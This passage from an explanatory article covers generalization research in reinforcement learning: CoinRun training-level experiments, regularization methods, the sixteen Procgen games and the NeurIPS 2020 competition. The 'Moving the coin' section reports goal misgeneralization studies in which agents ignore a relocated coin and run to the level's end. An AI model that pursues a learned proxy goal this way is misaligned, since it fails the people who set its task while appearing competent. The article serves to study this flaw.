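| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 5.6 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| 256,000 | 99.0 | 99.2 | −0.2 |
| Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 | −0.5 |

The game with the plainest graphics and fewest rules needed the most levels. With 16,000 levels, the gap between training and test performance was nearly 12 points, compared with 0.3 for IMPALA-CNN in CoinRun. Agents overfit similarly when given smaller images, which were enough for such a simple game.

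"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" suggests that memory may explain the maze agents' gap between training and test performance, because these agents have to remember where they have been and it is unclear how well suited an LSTM is to this. Agents with an LSTM did become nearly perfect given enough levels and time, so an LSTM can handle the task, but it may encourage overfitting when levels are scarce. The CoinRun-Platforms results count somewhat against this explanation. Those agents had the same kind of memory and also had to explore, yet their gap had almost vanished at 6,400 levels. However, they were far from mastering their training levels, while the maze agents solved over 90 percent of theirs. Isolating the effect of memory would require changing the network and keeping the game the same.

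In its announcement, OpenAI suggested studying how the number of levels an agent needs depends on the game's complexity. There is no obvious simple rule across these three games. The researchers later plotted similar curves for the sixteen Procgen games.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with other agents and tasks, using 20 runs for each result. Skipper, a planning agent, and the agents it was compared with all generalized better with more training tasks. An agent without planning did about as well as Skipper only when it got a new task in every episode, which is seldom possible outside a simulator. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on the learning method as well as the game and the network.

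### Why training scores rose with more levels

In all three games, test scores rose with every increase in the number of training levels, as OpenAI's researchers had expected. They were surprised that training scores could rise too, because in supervised learning a network usually does worse on its training examples as their number grows and it has more to fit. In CoinRun-Platforms, agents' training return fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600.

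In the other games, agents also solved a larger share of their training levels when the training set was larger. RandomMazes agents solved 92 percent of their training mazes with a set of 1,000 and 99 percent with a set of 16,000. In CoinRun, Nature-CNN agents finished 89 percent of their training levels with a set of 8,000 and 91 percent with an unlimited supply, a small difference.

The researchers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Even in CoinRun-Platforms, which has no difficulty setting, some levels are much easier than others. An agent can learn a skill on an easy level and then use it on a harder one, much as if a teacher had ordered the levels. With more levels, the agent is more likely to learn skills that work on many of them, including other levels in its training set.

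According to this explanation, an agent with 100 levels can do well by memorizing them. With 1,600 levels, it has too many to memorize in the available time but too few to learn general skills well. With hundreds of thousands of levels, what it learns on one helps with most others.

The explanation is plausible, and the study of arcade games by Justesen and colleagues offers some support, because their agents learned to win at Frogs only when they could start with easy levels. But OpenAI's researchers did not test the explanation. Variety alone might produce the same rise, because an agent that plays each level only a few times gains little from memorizing it. Training agents on equally large sets of levels, with and without the easiest ones, could separate the two explanations.

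Adding training levels doesn't always help when training time is fixed. One of the Mario agents mentioned earlier did worse on unseen levels when its training set grew.

### Moving the coin

Even a 98 percent success rate on new levels doesn't show whether an agent is seeking the coin or just running to the right end of the level, where the coin always is.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO and a network based on IMPALA-CNN for 200M timesteps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills in a new situation but used them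 to pursue the wrong goal.

In another test, agents could pass through the wall at the end of the level. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went through it and kept going right, so they had not been aiming for the wall either. Agents missed the coin much less often when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the main test on 50,000 levels. Their trained agent got the coin on 59.1 percent of them, and a script that moved right regardless of what was on the screen got it on 55.5 percent. Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) found that an agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by accident. Agents that trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

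Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on six times as many levels as OpenAI's largest fixed training set for CoinRun contained. That was plenty of levels, but in all of them going right also led to the coin.

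## CoinRun: regularization with 500 training levels

Adding training levels closes the gap in CoinRun, but most environments have no program to generate more. So OpenAI's researchers also kept the training set at 500 levels and tested which changes to the agents' training reduce overfitting.

The researchers chose 500 levels because agents trained on that many did badly enough on new levels for an improvement to show. With IMPALA-CNN, the larger of the two main networks, eliminating overfitting could add about 18 points to the test score, compared with half a point after training on 16,000 levels.

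OpenAI encouraged other researchers to train on the same 500 levels and compare test scores directly. Regularization had been neglected, and its benefit shows only on separate test levels. OpenAI had neglected it too, and conceded in a footnote to the announcement that its earlier agents had been overfitting.

### Four methods from supervised learning

The researchers ran each experiment three to five times with IMPALA-CNN and saw similar patterns with other networks. They published the results only as graphs, so the exact effect sizes below come from later studies.

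L2 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of the network's weights. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, write the basic update as follows:

new weight = (1 − learning rate × penalty coefficient) × old weight − learning rate × gradient

L2 regularization shrinks every weight a little at each update. The gradient, computed from the agent's recent experience, can offset this shrinkage, but it should rarely do so for a weight that responds to a quirk of only one of the 500 levels. OpenAI tried L2 coefficients up to 0.00025 and got the best results with 0.0001.

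Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, keeps the network from depending on any one combination of units. The researchers tried probabilities up to 0.25, and 0.1 worked best. Agents with dropout learned more slowly, so the researchers trained them for 512M timesteps instead of 256M. Dropout and L2 regularization both noticeably reduced the generalization gap, but dropout helped less despite the longer training.

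The third method, data augmentation, alters the training images. The researchers modified a technique called Cutout to cover parts of each image with several rectangles of varying sizes and random colours. If an agent has learned to jump when it sees a certain cloud, a rectangle will sometimes cover that cloud. The method resembles domain randomization, in which robotics researchers vary the look of a simulation to prepare a robot for the real world.

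The researchers added batch normalization after every convolutional layer. It rescales the layer's output using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. The result for each image then depends slightly on the other images in the batch, and this noise has a regularizing effect. During testing, the network uses running averages of the mean and variance instead. Both Cutout and batch normalization improved test scores significantly.

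### Random actions and a larger entropy bonus

The two remaining methods add randomness to the agent's play. In the first, the game replaces the agent's action with a random one at each timestep with a probability ε. In the second, the researchers increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its options open. The entropy of a policy at one timestep is

entropy = − sum over all actions of (probability × logarithm of the probability)

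With CoinRun's seven actions, the entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to choose one of them and 1.95 if all seven are equally likely. PPO multiplies the entropy by a coefficient and adds the result to the quantity it maximizes. The ordinary agents already used a coefficient of 0.01 and still overfit.

Random actions and a larger entropy bonus raised test scores by similar amounts, and OpenAI reported that both helped more than any of the four methods from supervised learning. But the agents with added randomness trained for 512M timesteps and those with L2 regularization for 256M, so the ranking doesn't come from a single controlled comparison. The researchers expected added randomness to help less in games that already have a lot of it.

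Combining L2 regularization, Cutout and batch normalization gave slightly better test scores than any one of them alone. The researchers thought the small gain might mean that the three methods address similar causes of overfitting. They had little success combining random actions or a high entropy bonus with the other methods, "for unknown reasons", and their announcement listed finding better combinations as future research.

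*An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) found that in CoinRun, batch normalization changed the size of the network's weights but random actions did not. The effect of random actions also depended heavily on the batch size, so they might not give the same benefit with different training settings.

### Why randomness did more in CoinRun than in mazes

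Earlier in 2018, Zhang and colleagues had found that sticky actions and random starts did little to stop agents from memorizing mazes. Their results conflict with the CoinRun results less than they seem to. The maze study's strictest test was whether agents could still memorize arbitrary rewards, but random starts did raise test scores slightly, and the CoinRun researchers were looking only for higher test scores. The maze agents also trained with an entropy bonus and still overfit, as did OpenAI's ordinary agents. OpenAI saw the benefit only when it increased the bonus, whereas the maze study tried only one level of stickiness in training.

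Mistakes are also more serious in CoinRun than in the mazes. A maze agent that takes a wrong step usually loses one timestep out of 200 and can walk back. In CoinRun, touching an obstacle is fatal, so a memorized sequence of tightly timed jumps will often fail if the game occasionally inserts a random action. An agent trained with these random actions has to leave a margin for error and keep track of its position.

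*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for this explanation. It compares overfit agents to speedrunners, players who have memorized a level and take a running jump because they remember that the landing is safe. On training levels that agents finished, agents trained on unlimited levels took on average about 5 timesteps longer than agents trained on 500, in episodes of 45 to 50 timesteps. The difference varied greatly between levels, and the study did not test random actions.

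Randomness can also help an agent that doesn't know what to do. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed this with a game in which an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. A DQN agent learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which is ideal for pictures it knows. When its answer to a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating it. A version that guessed at random after its first mistake did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

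For an agent without memory, the best strategy in this game is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If one label has an 80 percent chance and another 20 percent, the agent should choose the likelier label two thirds of the time. It will need 1.8 guesses on average, while an agent that always chooses the likelier label will get stuck forever on one in five pictures.

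The right amount of randomness therefore depends on how uncertain the agent is. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that don't account for this, including an entropy bonus, can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible policy. In Maze, one of the Procgen games, PPO agents trained with an entropy bonus on only 50 levels got worse at new mazes as training went on, and ended up doing worse than the random policy they started with.

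The researchers' alternative trains four PPO agents on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, so it acts more randomly when the agents disagree. With 200 training levels, this method beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish.

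The CoinRun results in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* fit this account. Agents finished 57 percent of new levels when they sampled each action from their policy's probabilities, but only 36 percent when they always took the most probable action. Agents acting at random finished 33 percent. The trained agents had only 8M timesteps of training and were far from mastering the game. In another Procgen game, FruitBot, always taking the most probable action worked better than sampling.

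### Retests with 500 levels

Igl and colleagues trained agents on OpenAI's 500 levels and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. All their agents used L2 regularization and Cutout. Adding batch normalization lowered the test score more than any other method they tried, and dropout also made results worse. Both findings come from three runs per method. OpenAI's best combination had been L2 regularization, Cutout and batch normalization, though it had found only a small benefit from the combination.

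They suggest that noise inside the network can harm reinforcement learning in ways that don't arise in supervised learning:

- An agent learns from its own play, so if noise makes it take a bad action and die, it never sees the rest of the level.
- PPO compares the probability of an action before and after an update, and noise changes that probability even when the network has learned nothing.
- Noise makes the network's estimates of future reward less reliable, and PPO uses these estimates to judge which actions turned out well.

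Random actions can end an episode early, which may explain why OpenAI had trouble combining them with other methods. If L2 regularization and Cutout already prevent most of the overfitting that random actions would prevent, adding them still ends episodes early but does little to reduce overfitting.

To reduce the harm, Igl and colleagues switched the noise off while the agent played and while it estimated future reward, and used it only in part of the update. Dropout then did less damage but still didn't help. Their best agent combined this technique with an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the network's internal summary of each image and penalizes unnecessary information in that summary. This agent clearly outperformed agents with only L2 regularization and Cutout.

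Bertran and colleagues also used 500 training levels and 256M timesteps, and published exact scores. The table gives the percentage of levels finished. Their agents had memory, so the scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

| Training method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 97.4 | 74.7 |
| Batch normalization and L2 | 95.6 | 74.9 |
| Batch normalization, L2 and Cutout | 93.6 | 79.9 |
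| Ensemble of policies | 95.4 | 82.3 |
| Unlimited levels | 91.4 | 90.5 |

Adding L2 regularization to batch normalization brought no measurable gain, but adding Cutout raised the test score by 5 points and lowered the training score by 2. In OpenAI's experiments, doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 levels had raised the test score by a similar amount.

The researchers' own method, the ensemble, divides the training levels into subsets and learns a separate policy for each, but the agent always acts on the average of all the policies. A shortcut that works in only one subset therefore has little influence on the agent's actions. Even so, the ensemble's success rate on new levels was 8 percentage points lower than that of agents trained on unlimited levels.

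### New scenery and other games

In the tests described so far, new levels have different layouts but use the same set of backgrounds and monsters as the training levels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested in *Network Randomization* whether the methods also help with unfamiliar scenery. They trained agents on a single CoinRun level for 100M timesteps, then changed only the style of the background. Ordinary PPO agents finished the original level every time and the altered versions 35 percent of the time.

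With OpenAI's recommended settings, this figure was 34 percent with L2 regularization, 32 percent with batch normalization and 25 percent with dropout. Cutout raised it to 42 percent. Results varied by 5 to 13 points between runs, so none of these differences is reliable. The researchers' own method passes each image through a layer of random filters that changes at every update. This scrambles colours and textures but keeps shapes recognizable. Agents trained this way reached 78 percent. In a larger CoinRun test with unfamiliar scenery, the method reached 58.7 percent and Cutout 39.8 percent.

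Tests on Procgen supported OpenAI's prediction that the best form of augmentation would vary between games. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) found that randomly cropping the image or cutting out parts of it significantly improved test scores in BigFish and StarPilot, but helped less in Jumper, where the agent must navigate unfamiliar layouts. In a modified CoinRun, methods that change colours worked better than cropping. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared eight kinds of augmentation on all sixteen Procgen games and found that cropping worked best in half of them, so it also developed ways to select an augmentation automatically for each game.

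*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) introduces a regularization penalty that favours simpler functions and applies it to the part of a PPO agent that chooses actions. With 500 training levels at Procgen's hard setting, the penalty led to higher final test scores in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot and to faster learning in Jumper. Four games provide broader evidence than CoinRun alone, but the effects of augmentation differ between games, so these results may not hold in Procgen's other twelve.

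Comparing such results across studies requires knowing how each one tested its agents. In 2026, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. The eleven that tested agents on new levels all sampled the actions of PPO and similar agents from the policy's probabilities, though nine did not set this rule explicitly in their testing code. The choice between sampling an action and taking the most probable one matters especially for the entropy bonus, because a larger bonus makes the policy more random and so widens the difference between the two methods.

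## Procgen: sixteen games and the rules for testing on them

On December 3, 2019, a year after CoinRun, OpenAI released fifteen more games with generated levels and combined them with CoinRun in the Procgen Benchmark. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that CoinRun had helped it measure generalization but was "still only a single environment" and probably did not represent all the challenges that agents face. For example, a method that reduces overfitting in a platform game might not help an agent that steers a spaceship.

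### Variety between games and within each

The Atari benchmark has a wide variety of games but very little variety within each one, while CoinRun is a single game with widely varied levels. Cobbe and colleagues wanted both kinds of variety, so that researchers could check whether a result holds in many games while still testing each agent on new levels.

One existing alternative was Obstacle Tower, a 3D game with generated levels that requires planning as well as quick reactions. The researchers granted that studying one complex environment has advantages but preferred many different ones. Dota and StarCraft are far more complex than any Procgen game, but OpenAI considered them too slow to experiment with, especially for anyone who wants to use more than one such game. Procgen games can run more than four times as fast as the console games in Gym Retro.

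OpenAI said in its announcement that the benchmark was meant to measure how quickly an agent "learns generalizable skills", and that it hoped the benchmark would help researchers create better algorithms. The paper says the benchmark is for measuring generalization and sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given number of timesteps. Neither text gives safety as a purpose, and the paper mentions safety only when discussing Safety Gym, another OpenAI benchmark that also randomizes its layouts.

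### The sixteen games

In every game, the generator chooses the artwork and the background. The table lists what else it varies and the older game, if any, that the researchers name as a model.

| Game | Player's task | What the generator varies | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish, avoid larger ones | When and where fish appear | – |
| BossFight | Dodge a large starship's fire and destroy it | The boss's health and attacks, rounds, meteors | – |
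| CaveFlyer | Fly through caves to a friendly ship | Caves, enemies, targets, obstacles, goal | Asteroids |
| Chaser | Collect all the orbs in a maze, avoid enemies | Maze, power-up stars, enemies | Ms. Pac-Man |
| Climber | Climb platforms and collect stars | Platforms, stars, monsters | – |
| CoinRun | Reach the coin at the far right | Sections, crates, obstacles | – |
| Dodgeball | Hit all enemies with balls, avoid the walls | Rooms, enemies | Berzerk |
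| FruitBot | Steer through gaps and collect only fruit | Walls, gaps, objects, gates | – |
| Heist | Use keys to reach a locked-up gem | Maze, locks, keys | – |
| Jumper | Find a carrot with the help of a compass | Layout, spikes | – |
| Leaper | Cross roads and a river | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs | Frogger |
| Maze | Find the cheese | Size and layout of the maze | – |
| Miner | Dig for diamonds, then reach the exit | Boulders, diamonds, exit | Boulder Dash |
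| Ninja | Jump across ledges to a mushroom | Platforms, bombs | – |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones | Ship types, timing, positions, obstacles | – |
| StarPilot | Dodge and shoot enemies | Types and timing of enemies and obstacles | – |

CaveFlyer borrows only its steering from Asteroids. Miner and Leaper also draw directly on the study of generated arcade games by Justesen and colleagues.

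Procgen's version of CoinRun no longer paints squares showing the character's velocity into the picture, which Cobbe and colleagues say makes the game significantly harder. By default the agent still sees only one picture at a time. Researchers can turn the squares back on, but scores from the standard version are not comparable with those in the CoinRun paper, even when both agents trained on 500 levels.

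### How a program builds a maze or a cave

Maze, Heist and Chaser all use Kruskal's algorithm, which the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published in 1956 as a way to connect a set of points at the lowest total cost. O’Reilly's *Kruskal’s (Randomized)* describes the version for mazes. In terms of walls, it works like this:

1. Start with a grid in which walls separate all the cells, and put each cell in a set of its own.
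2. Pick a random wall between two neighbouring cells.
3. If the two cells are in different sets, remove the wall and merge the sets. If they are in the same set, leave the wall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the cells are in one set.

Each removal reduces the number of sets by one. A grid of 3 by 3 cells starts with nine sets and 12 inner walls, so the program removes eight walls to join them into one set and leaves four. Two cells in the same set already have a route between them, and the program never opens a second one. The finished maze therefore has exactly one route between any two cells, and the mouse can reach the cheese wherever it is. The method is also fast. According to the University of Waterloo's *Maze Generation*, creating a maze this way takes about as long as printing it.

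In Maze, the size ranges from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, and every size is equally likely. The game resembles RandomMazes from the CoinRun paper, but the agent sees the whole maze, so it doesn't have to remember where it has been. Chaser's generator removes walls until the maze has no dead ends, where enemies could trap the player. Heist's generator places locks and keys so that the level stays solvable.

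CaveFlyer's caves come from a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell repeatedly changes according to the state of its neighbours. A cave generator of this kind typically starts by randomly making each cell rock or open space. It then applies a rule such as "a cell becomes rock if at least five of the eight cells around it are rock, and otherwise becomes open". This removes single rocks in open areas and fills small holes in solid rock, so after a few rounds the random grid has turned into irregular caverns.

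Unlike Kruskal's algorithm, such a rule does not guarantee that the caverns connect, so a generator needs another way to make sure the player can reach the goal. CaveFlyer's generator also removes passages that don't lead to the goal, so the agent doesn't have to remember which ones it has tried. Jumper's generator applies a cellular automaton to a maze-like pattern, then roughens long vertical walls so that the player, a bunny, can use the irregular ledges to climb them.

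### What the games have in common

All sixteen games give the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and a choice of 15 actions, so the same training program works for every game. Some actions do nothing in some games. The games run at thousands of timesteps per second on a single processor core, including the time to draw the images.

The researchers gave the level generators as much freedom as each game's rules allow. The level seed is the only source of randomness, and it determines even the seemingly random decisions of Chaser's enemies. An agent could therefore memorize a single level, as the Brute memorized Atari games, and only the supply of different levels prevents this from working.

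Playing well depends mostly on recognizing objects and reacting to them. By default, the games require little exploration or memory, but some have variants that require more. For eight games, the researchers picked one hard level on which a random player almost never finds a reward. PPO scored 0 on all eight after 200M timesteps. These variants test only exploration, because the agent only ever plays one level.

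The paper says six games have memory variants but names seven: CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball, Miner, Jumper, Maze and Heist. CoinRun may be listed by mistake. All the memory variants have larger levels, but the researchers describe a further change for each of the other six games. CaveFlyer and Jumper keep their dead ends, and in the other four the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.

In the instructions for the code, OpenAI reports that in about 7 percent of Jumper's levels the player starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot, so the episode ends after one action, nearly always with no reward. In about 0.5 percent of CaveFlyer's levels, the player starts next to an enemy and dies immediately whatever it does. Cobbe and colleagues had believed that more than 99 percent of the levels in each game were solvable, which was wrong for Jumper.

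OpenAI left these bugs in place to keep new results comparable with published ones. The developers of *Procgen Gymnasium*, a later version for current software, also left the game code unchanged. A few impossible levels lower every algorithm's score by about the same amount, so they have little effect on comparisons between algorithms, but they make it harder to tell how close an agent is to perfect play.

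### Training levels, timesteps and cost

Each game has an easy and a hard setting, which determine the range of levels that the generator produces. Individual levels within each setting vary greatly in difficulty. Researchers measure generalization by training an agent on a fixed set of levels and testing it zero-shot on the full distribution. They measure sample efficiency by training and testing on the full distribution.

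| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels in the generalization test | 500 | 200 |
| Timesteps per game | 200M | 25M |
| GPU-hours per game | about 24 | about 3 |
| GPU-hours for all 16 games | about 384 | about 48 |

A GPU-hour is an hour of work for one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train most neural networks. With a single processor, one run through the suite takes about 16 days on hard and 2 days on easy. Three repetitions take about 48 days on hard and 6 on easy, and a researcher who also wants to measure sample efficiency has to train a second group of agents. So OpenAI provided the easy setting for researchers with less computing power.

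Cobbe and colleagues call the choice of 200M timesteps arbitrary but note that it follows Atari precedent. For Atari, however, 200M usually refers to frames, which amount to only 40 or 50 million timesteps. A person playing Procgen games at the intended speed of 15 timesteps per second would need about 154 days of nonstop play to reach 200M timesteps.

Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because agents start to generalize at around that number. They also tried training sets of other sizes, but thought repeating that whole experiment for every new algorithm would take too much computation. As with CoinRun, a setting in their published code selects the same 500 levels.

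*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes these combinations of levels and timesteps as the standard protocol, but not every study follows it. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents for CoinRun and Jumper on 100 hard levels and tested them on 100 others. Such results can show whether one method beats another within the study, but they shouldn't be compared with results from agents trained on 500 levels.

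### One score for sixteen games

A perfect CoinRun agent scores 10 and a perfect BigFish agent scores 40, so a plain average would give BigFish too much influence. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale each game's average return before they combine the games:

normalized return = (return − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

CoinRun has a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 10. An agent with an average return of 8 has a normalized return of (8 − 5) ÷ (10 − 5) = 0.6.

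The minimum is the score of a blind agent, trained with the picture covered up. As in OpenAI's original version of CoinRun, the coin is the only source of reward, and in Procgen it is worth 10 points. The blind agent's score of 5 therefore means that it finished half the levels. It could not see pits or monsters, but it could still learn which buttons work best on average, presumably by running right and jumping a lot. An agent that finishes 80 percent of levels has covered only 60 percent of the distance between the blind agent's score and a perfect score.

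In the earlier CoinRun experiments, agents that trained on 100 levels finished 67 percent of new ones, which would be a normalized return of about a third. The comparison is rough because those agents played a different version of CoinRun and could see the character's velocity.

In Maze, the blind agent scored 4 out of 10 on the hard setting, so it found the cheese in about 40 percent of the mazes. Many of these were probably small enough to solve by wandering. FruitBot's minimum on the hard setting is −0.5, because the agent loses points for picking up anything other than fruit. Some text copies of the paper misprint this minimum as 5, which would lower the normalized return of an agent that scores 10 from 0.38 to 0.23.

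The maximum means different things in different games. In eleven games, it follows from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, the researchers generated many levels and averaged the highest possible scores. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of a PPO agent trained for 8B timesteps, forty times the usual amount, and judged its play to be very close to optimal. A better agent could still get a normalized return above 1 in these two games. In Jumper, even a perfect agent can't reach 1. If 7 percent of levels end immediately without a reward, a perfect agent's average return is 9.3, which normalizes to 0.92 on the hard setting.

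The benchmark score is the mean over the games. Cobbe and colleagues preferred the mean to the median because they had designed the games to be similarly difficult and saw no outliers. Improvement in any game also raises the mean, whereas large gains in an agent's worst games can leave the median unchanged.

### Little control over what changes

In Procgen, as in CoinRun, a researcher who chooses only seeds can't control how the test levels differ from the training levels. Kirk and colleagues, who surveyed 55 environments for testing generalization, write that such benchmarks test generalization broadly but make it hard to work on any specific problem.

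*Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a case of this problem. Its method trains a network to represent features of a picture, such as colour and position, separately. To measure how well it separates them, the researchers needed to hold some features fixed, which they could not do in Procgen.

Procgen's two difficulty settings give researchers little control over how hard the levels are. Tan and colleagues show that some levels on the easy setting are harder than some on the hard setting. The setting also stays the same throughout a training run, so a researcher cannot raise the difficulty as the agent improves.

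One reply is that Cobbe and colleagues wanted agents to cope with every kind of variation at once, which they considered more relevant than mastering a handful of fixed levels. That is a good reason to use Procgen to rank general-purpose algorithms, but it doesn't help a researcher find out why one of them fails.

OpenAI's instructions for the package also list several options besides the choice between easy and hard, which Tan and colleagues describe as the only one available. Users can replace the backgrounds with plain black, limit a game to one visual theme or replace the artwork with single-colour rectangles. They could, for instance, train an agent without backgrounds and test it with them. But these options mostly affect how a game looks, and none of them sets the number of lanes in Leaper.

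For that, a researcher has to change the code, which is public and often under 300 lines per game. Several groups have done so. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains agents on modified games with a single background, then tests them separately on the same levels with new backgrounds and on new levels with the old background. The version by Tan and colleagues lets users choose settings such as the number of lanes and change them between episodes.

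The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* lets researchers withhold a share of the backgrounds, player characters, enemies or platform difficulties during training and then include them in the test. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) Every game except Chaser and Plunder has at least one of these options. The benchmark's developers argue that methods that help on new levels from the same distribution often fail after even a small change in the distribution, and that testing on a changed distribution is far more useful for agents that will be used outside the simulator.

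These modifications largely address the criticism for researchers willing to use them, but each has its own rules, so results from one cannot be compared with results from another or from the original. Building control into a benchmark from the start avoids some of this problem. In *Avalon* (2022), which has generated 3D worlds, researchers can set features such as cliff height and the number of predators. Avalon and the earlier Obstacle Tower both have the mixture of generated and adjustable features that Kirk and colleagues recommend.

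### Hidden games: the NeurIPS 2020 competition

Testing on new levels can reveal that an agent has overfit to its training levels, but not that a researcher has tuned an algorithm to these sixteen games. Anyone can download the games, try hundreds of settings and publish the best result.

OpenAI and the competition platform AIcrowd addressed this problem in a contest at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference. Besides the sixteen public games, they used four that participants never saw (Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone). Teams submitted their training code instead of finished agents. The organizers' system used the code to train a new agent for each game, so no team could choose settings for a hidden game by playing it. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the design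 and the results.

Each agent had 8M timesteps and two hours on one graphics processor. AIcrowd explained that 8M timesteps were enough for ordinary PPO to make real progress but too few for it to finish learning most of the games.

The competition had four stages:

- The warm-up round used only CoinRun.
- In Round 1, the hidden game Caterpillar counted for half the score, and CoinRun, BigFish and Miner together made up the other half.
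- In Round 2, which was open to the best 50 teams, six public games counted for half and the four hidden games for the other half.
- In the final, the organizers tested the ten best teams on all twenty games, with equal weight for each.

The final had two tracks. Agents in the sample efficiency track could train on unlimited levels, while those in the generalization track had only 200 levels per game. Agents in both tracks then played 1,000 random levels of each game. In all, 545 people from 44 countries registered, and the organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions.

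The table shows the mean normalized returns of six of the ten finalists and of the organizers' PPO baseline.

| Team | Algorithm | Generalization | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Alpha | not stated | 0.519 | 0.707 |
| Gamma | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.369 | 0.692 |
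| Baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

The Toyota Research Institute's team, TRI, won both tracks. It used Phasic Policy Gradient, an extension of PPO by Cobbe and others at OpenAI. This method partly separates learning what to do from learning to predict future rewards, so that the agent can reuse more of its experience. TRI also randomly shifted the training images and gave agents a small penalty for actions that do nothing.

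Both tracks tested agents on the full distribution, so the difference between a team's two scores shows how much it lost by training on only 200 levels. TRI lost 0.16, while Joao Schapke lost 0.29 and fell from second place to eighth. An algorithm that learns quickly from unlimited levels may therefore not generalize well from a few.

MSRL came second in generalization with ordinary PPO. It used L2 regularization, a larger network and carefully chosen settings, and found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalization or dropout. Gamma's agents sometimes got stuck in one place when they always took the most probable action, but died too often from random moves when they sampled from the policy's probabilities. The team kept the sampling but made the likelier actions even likelier, which raised its scores in every game.

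Almost all the teams improved their results significantly by tuning their settings. MSRL scored more than two and a half times as high as the baseline, although both used PPO. Some of that difference comes from MSRL's larger network and regularization, but when tuning matters this much, a benchmark needs games that teams can't tune on.

The hidden games protected less against tuning to the public games than the organizers had planned. AIcrowd had announced that the hidden games would count as much as all the public games together in the full evaluation on twenty games, but they made up only a fifth of the final score. A method could therefore do well overall even if it did badly on the hidden games, and the final ranking doesn't separate results on the public and hidden games. Teams also got some feedback on Caterpillar, a game they couldn't see, because their scores included it from Round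 1 onward.

AIcrowd had also said that it would average the finalists' results over three training runs, but the organizers took the best of the three, which raises all the scores and favours methods whose results vary a lot. In *How were generalization scores calculated?*, on the competition's forum, Linasklim asked why some teams had scored higher in generalization than in sample efficiency, when sample efficiency should be the easier track. The reply confirmed the best-of-three rule. In the published results, all ten finalists scored lower in generalization than in sample efficiency.

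AIcrowd promised to release the four hidden games after the competition. Researchers can then tune their algorithms to those games too, so another competition of this kind would need new hidden games.

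## Procgen: the baseline results of 2019

OpenAI published the sixteen games along with five experiments on how well existing algorithms play them. PPO agents overfit strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and agents that trained on levels in a fixed order did very badly once the order changed. Wider networks did better on new levels, and PPO gave more consistent results than Rainbow.

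Cobbe and colleagues published the scores as curves instead of tables, so scores described below as readings are estimates from the graphs. Unless stated otherwise, OpenAI's agents used PPO and IMPALA-CNN and trained for 200M timesteps on the hard setting.

### Training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels

The largest experiment extended the CoinRun study to all sixteen games. For each game, the researchers made seven training sets, with 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 levels. They trained agents on each set and tested them on the full distribution of levels, with four runs per set. At about 24 GPU-hours each, the 448 training runs would take nearly 15 months on a single GPU.

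Agents overfit strongly to small sets of training levels in almost all the games, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. OpenAI gave a much smaller number in its announcement, writing that agents in every game need "500–1000 different levels before they can generalize to new levels".

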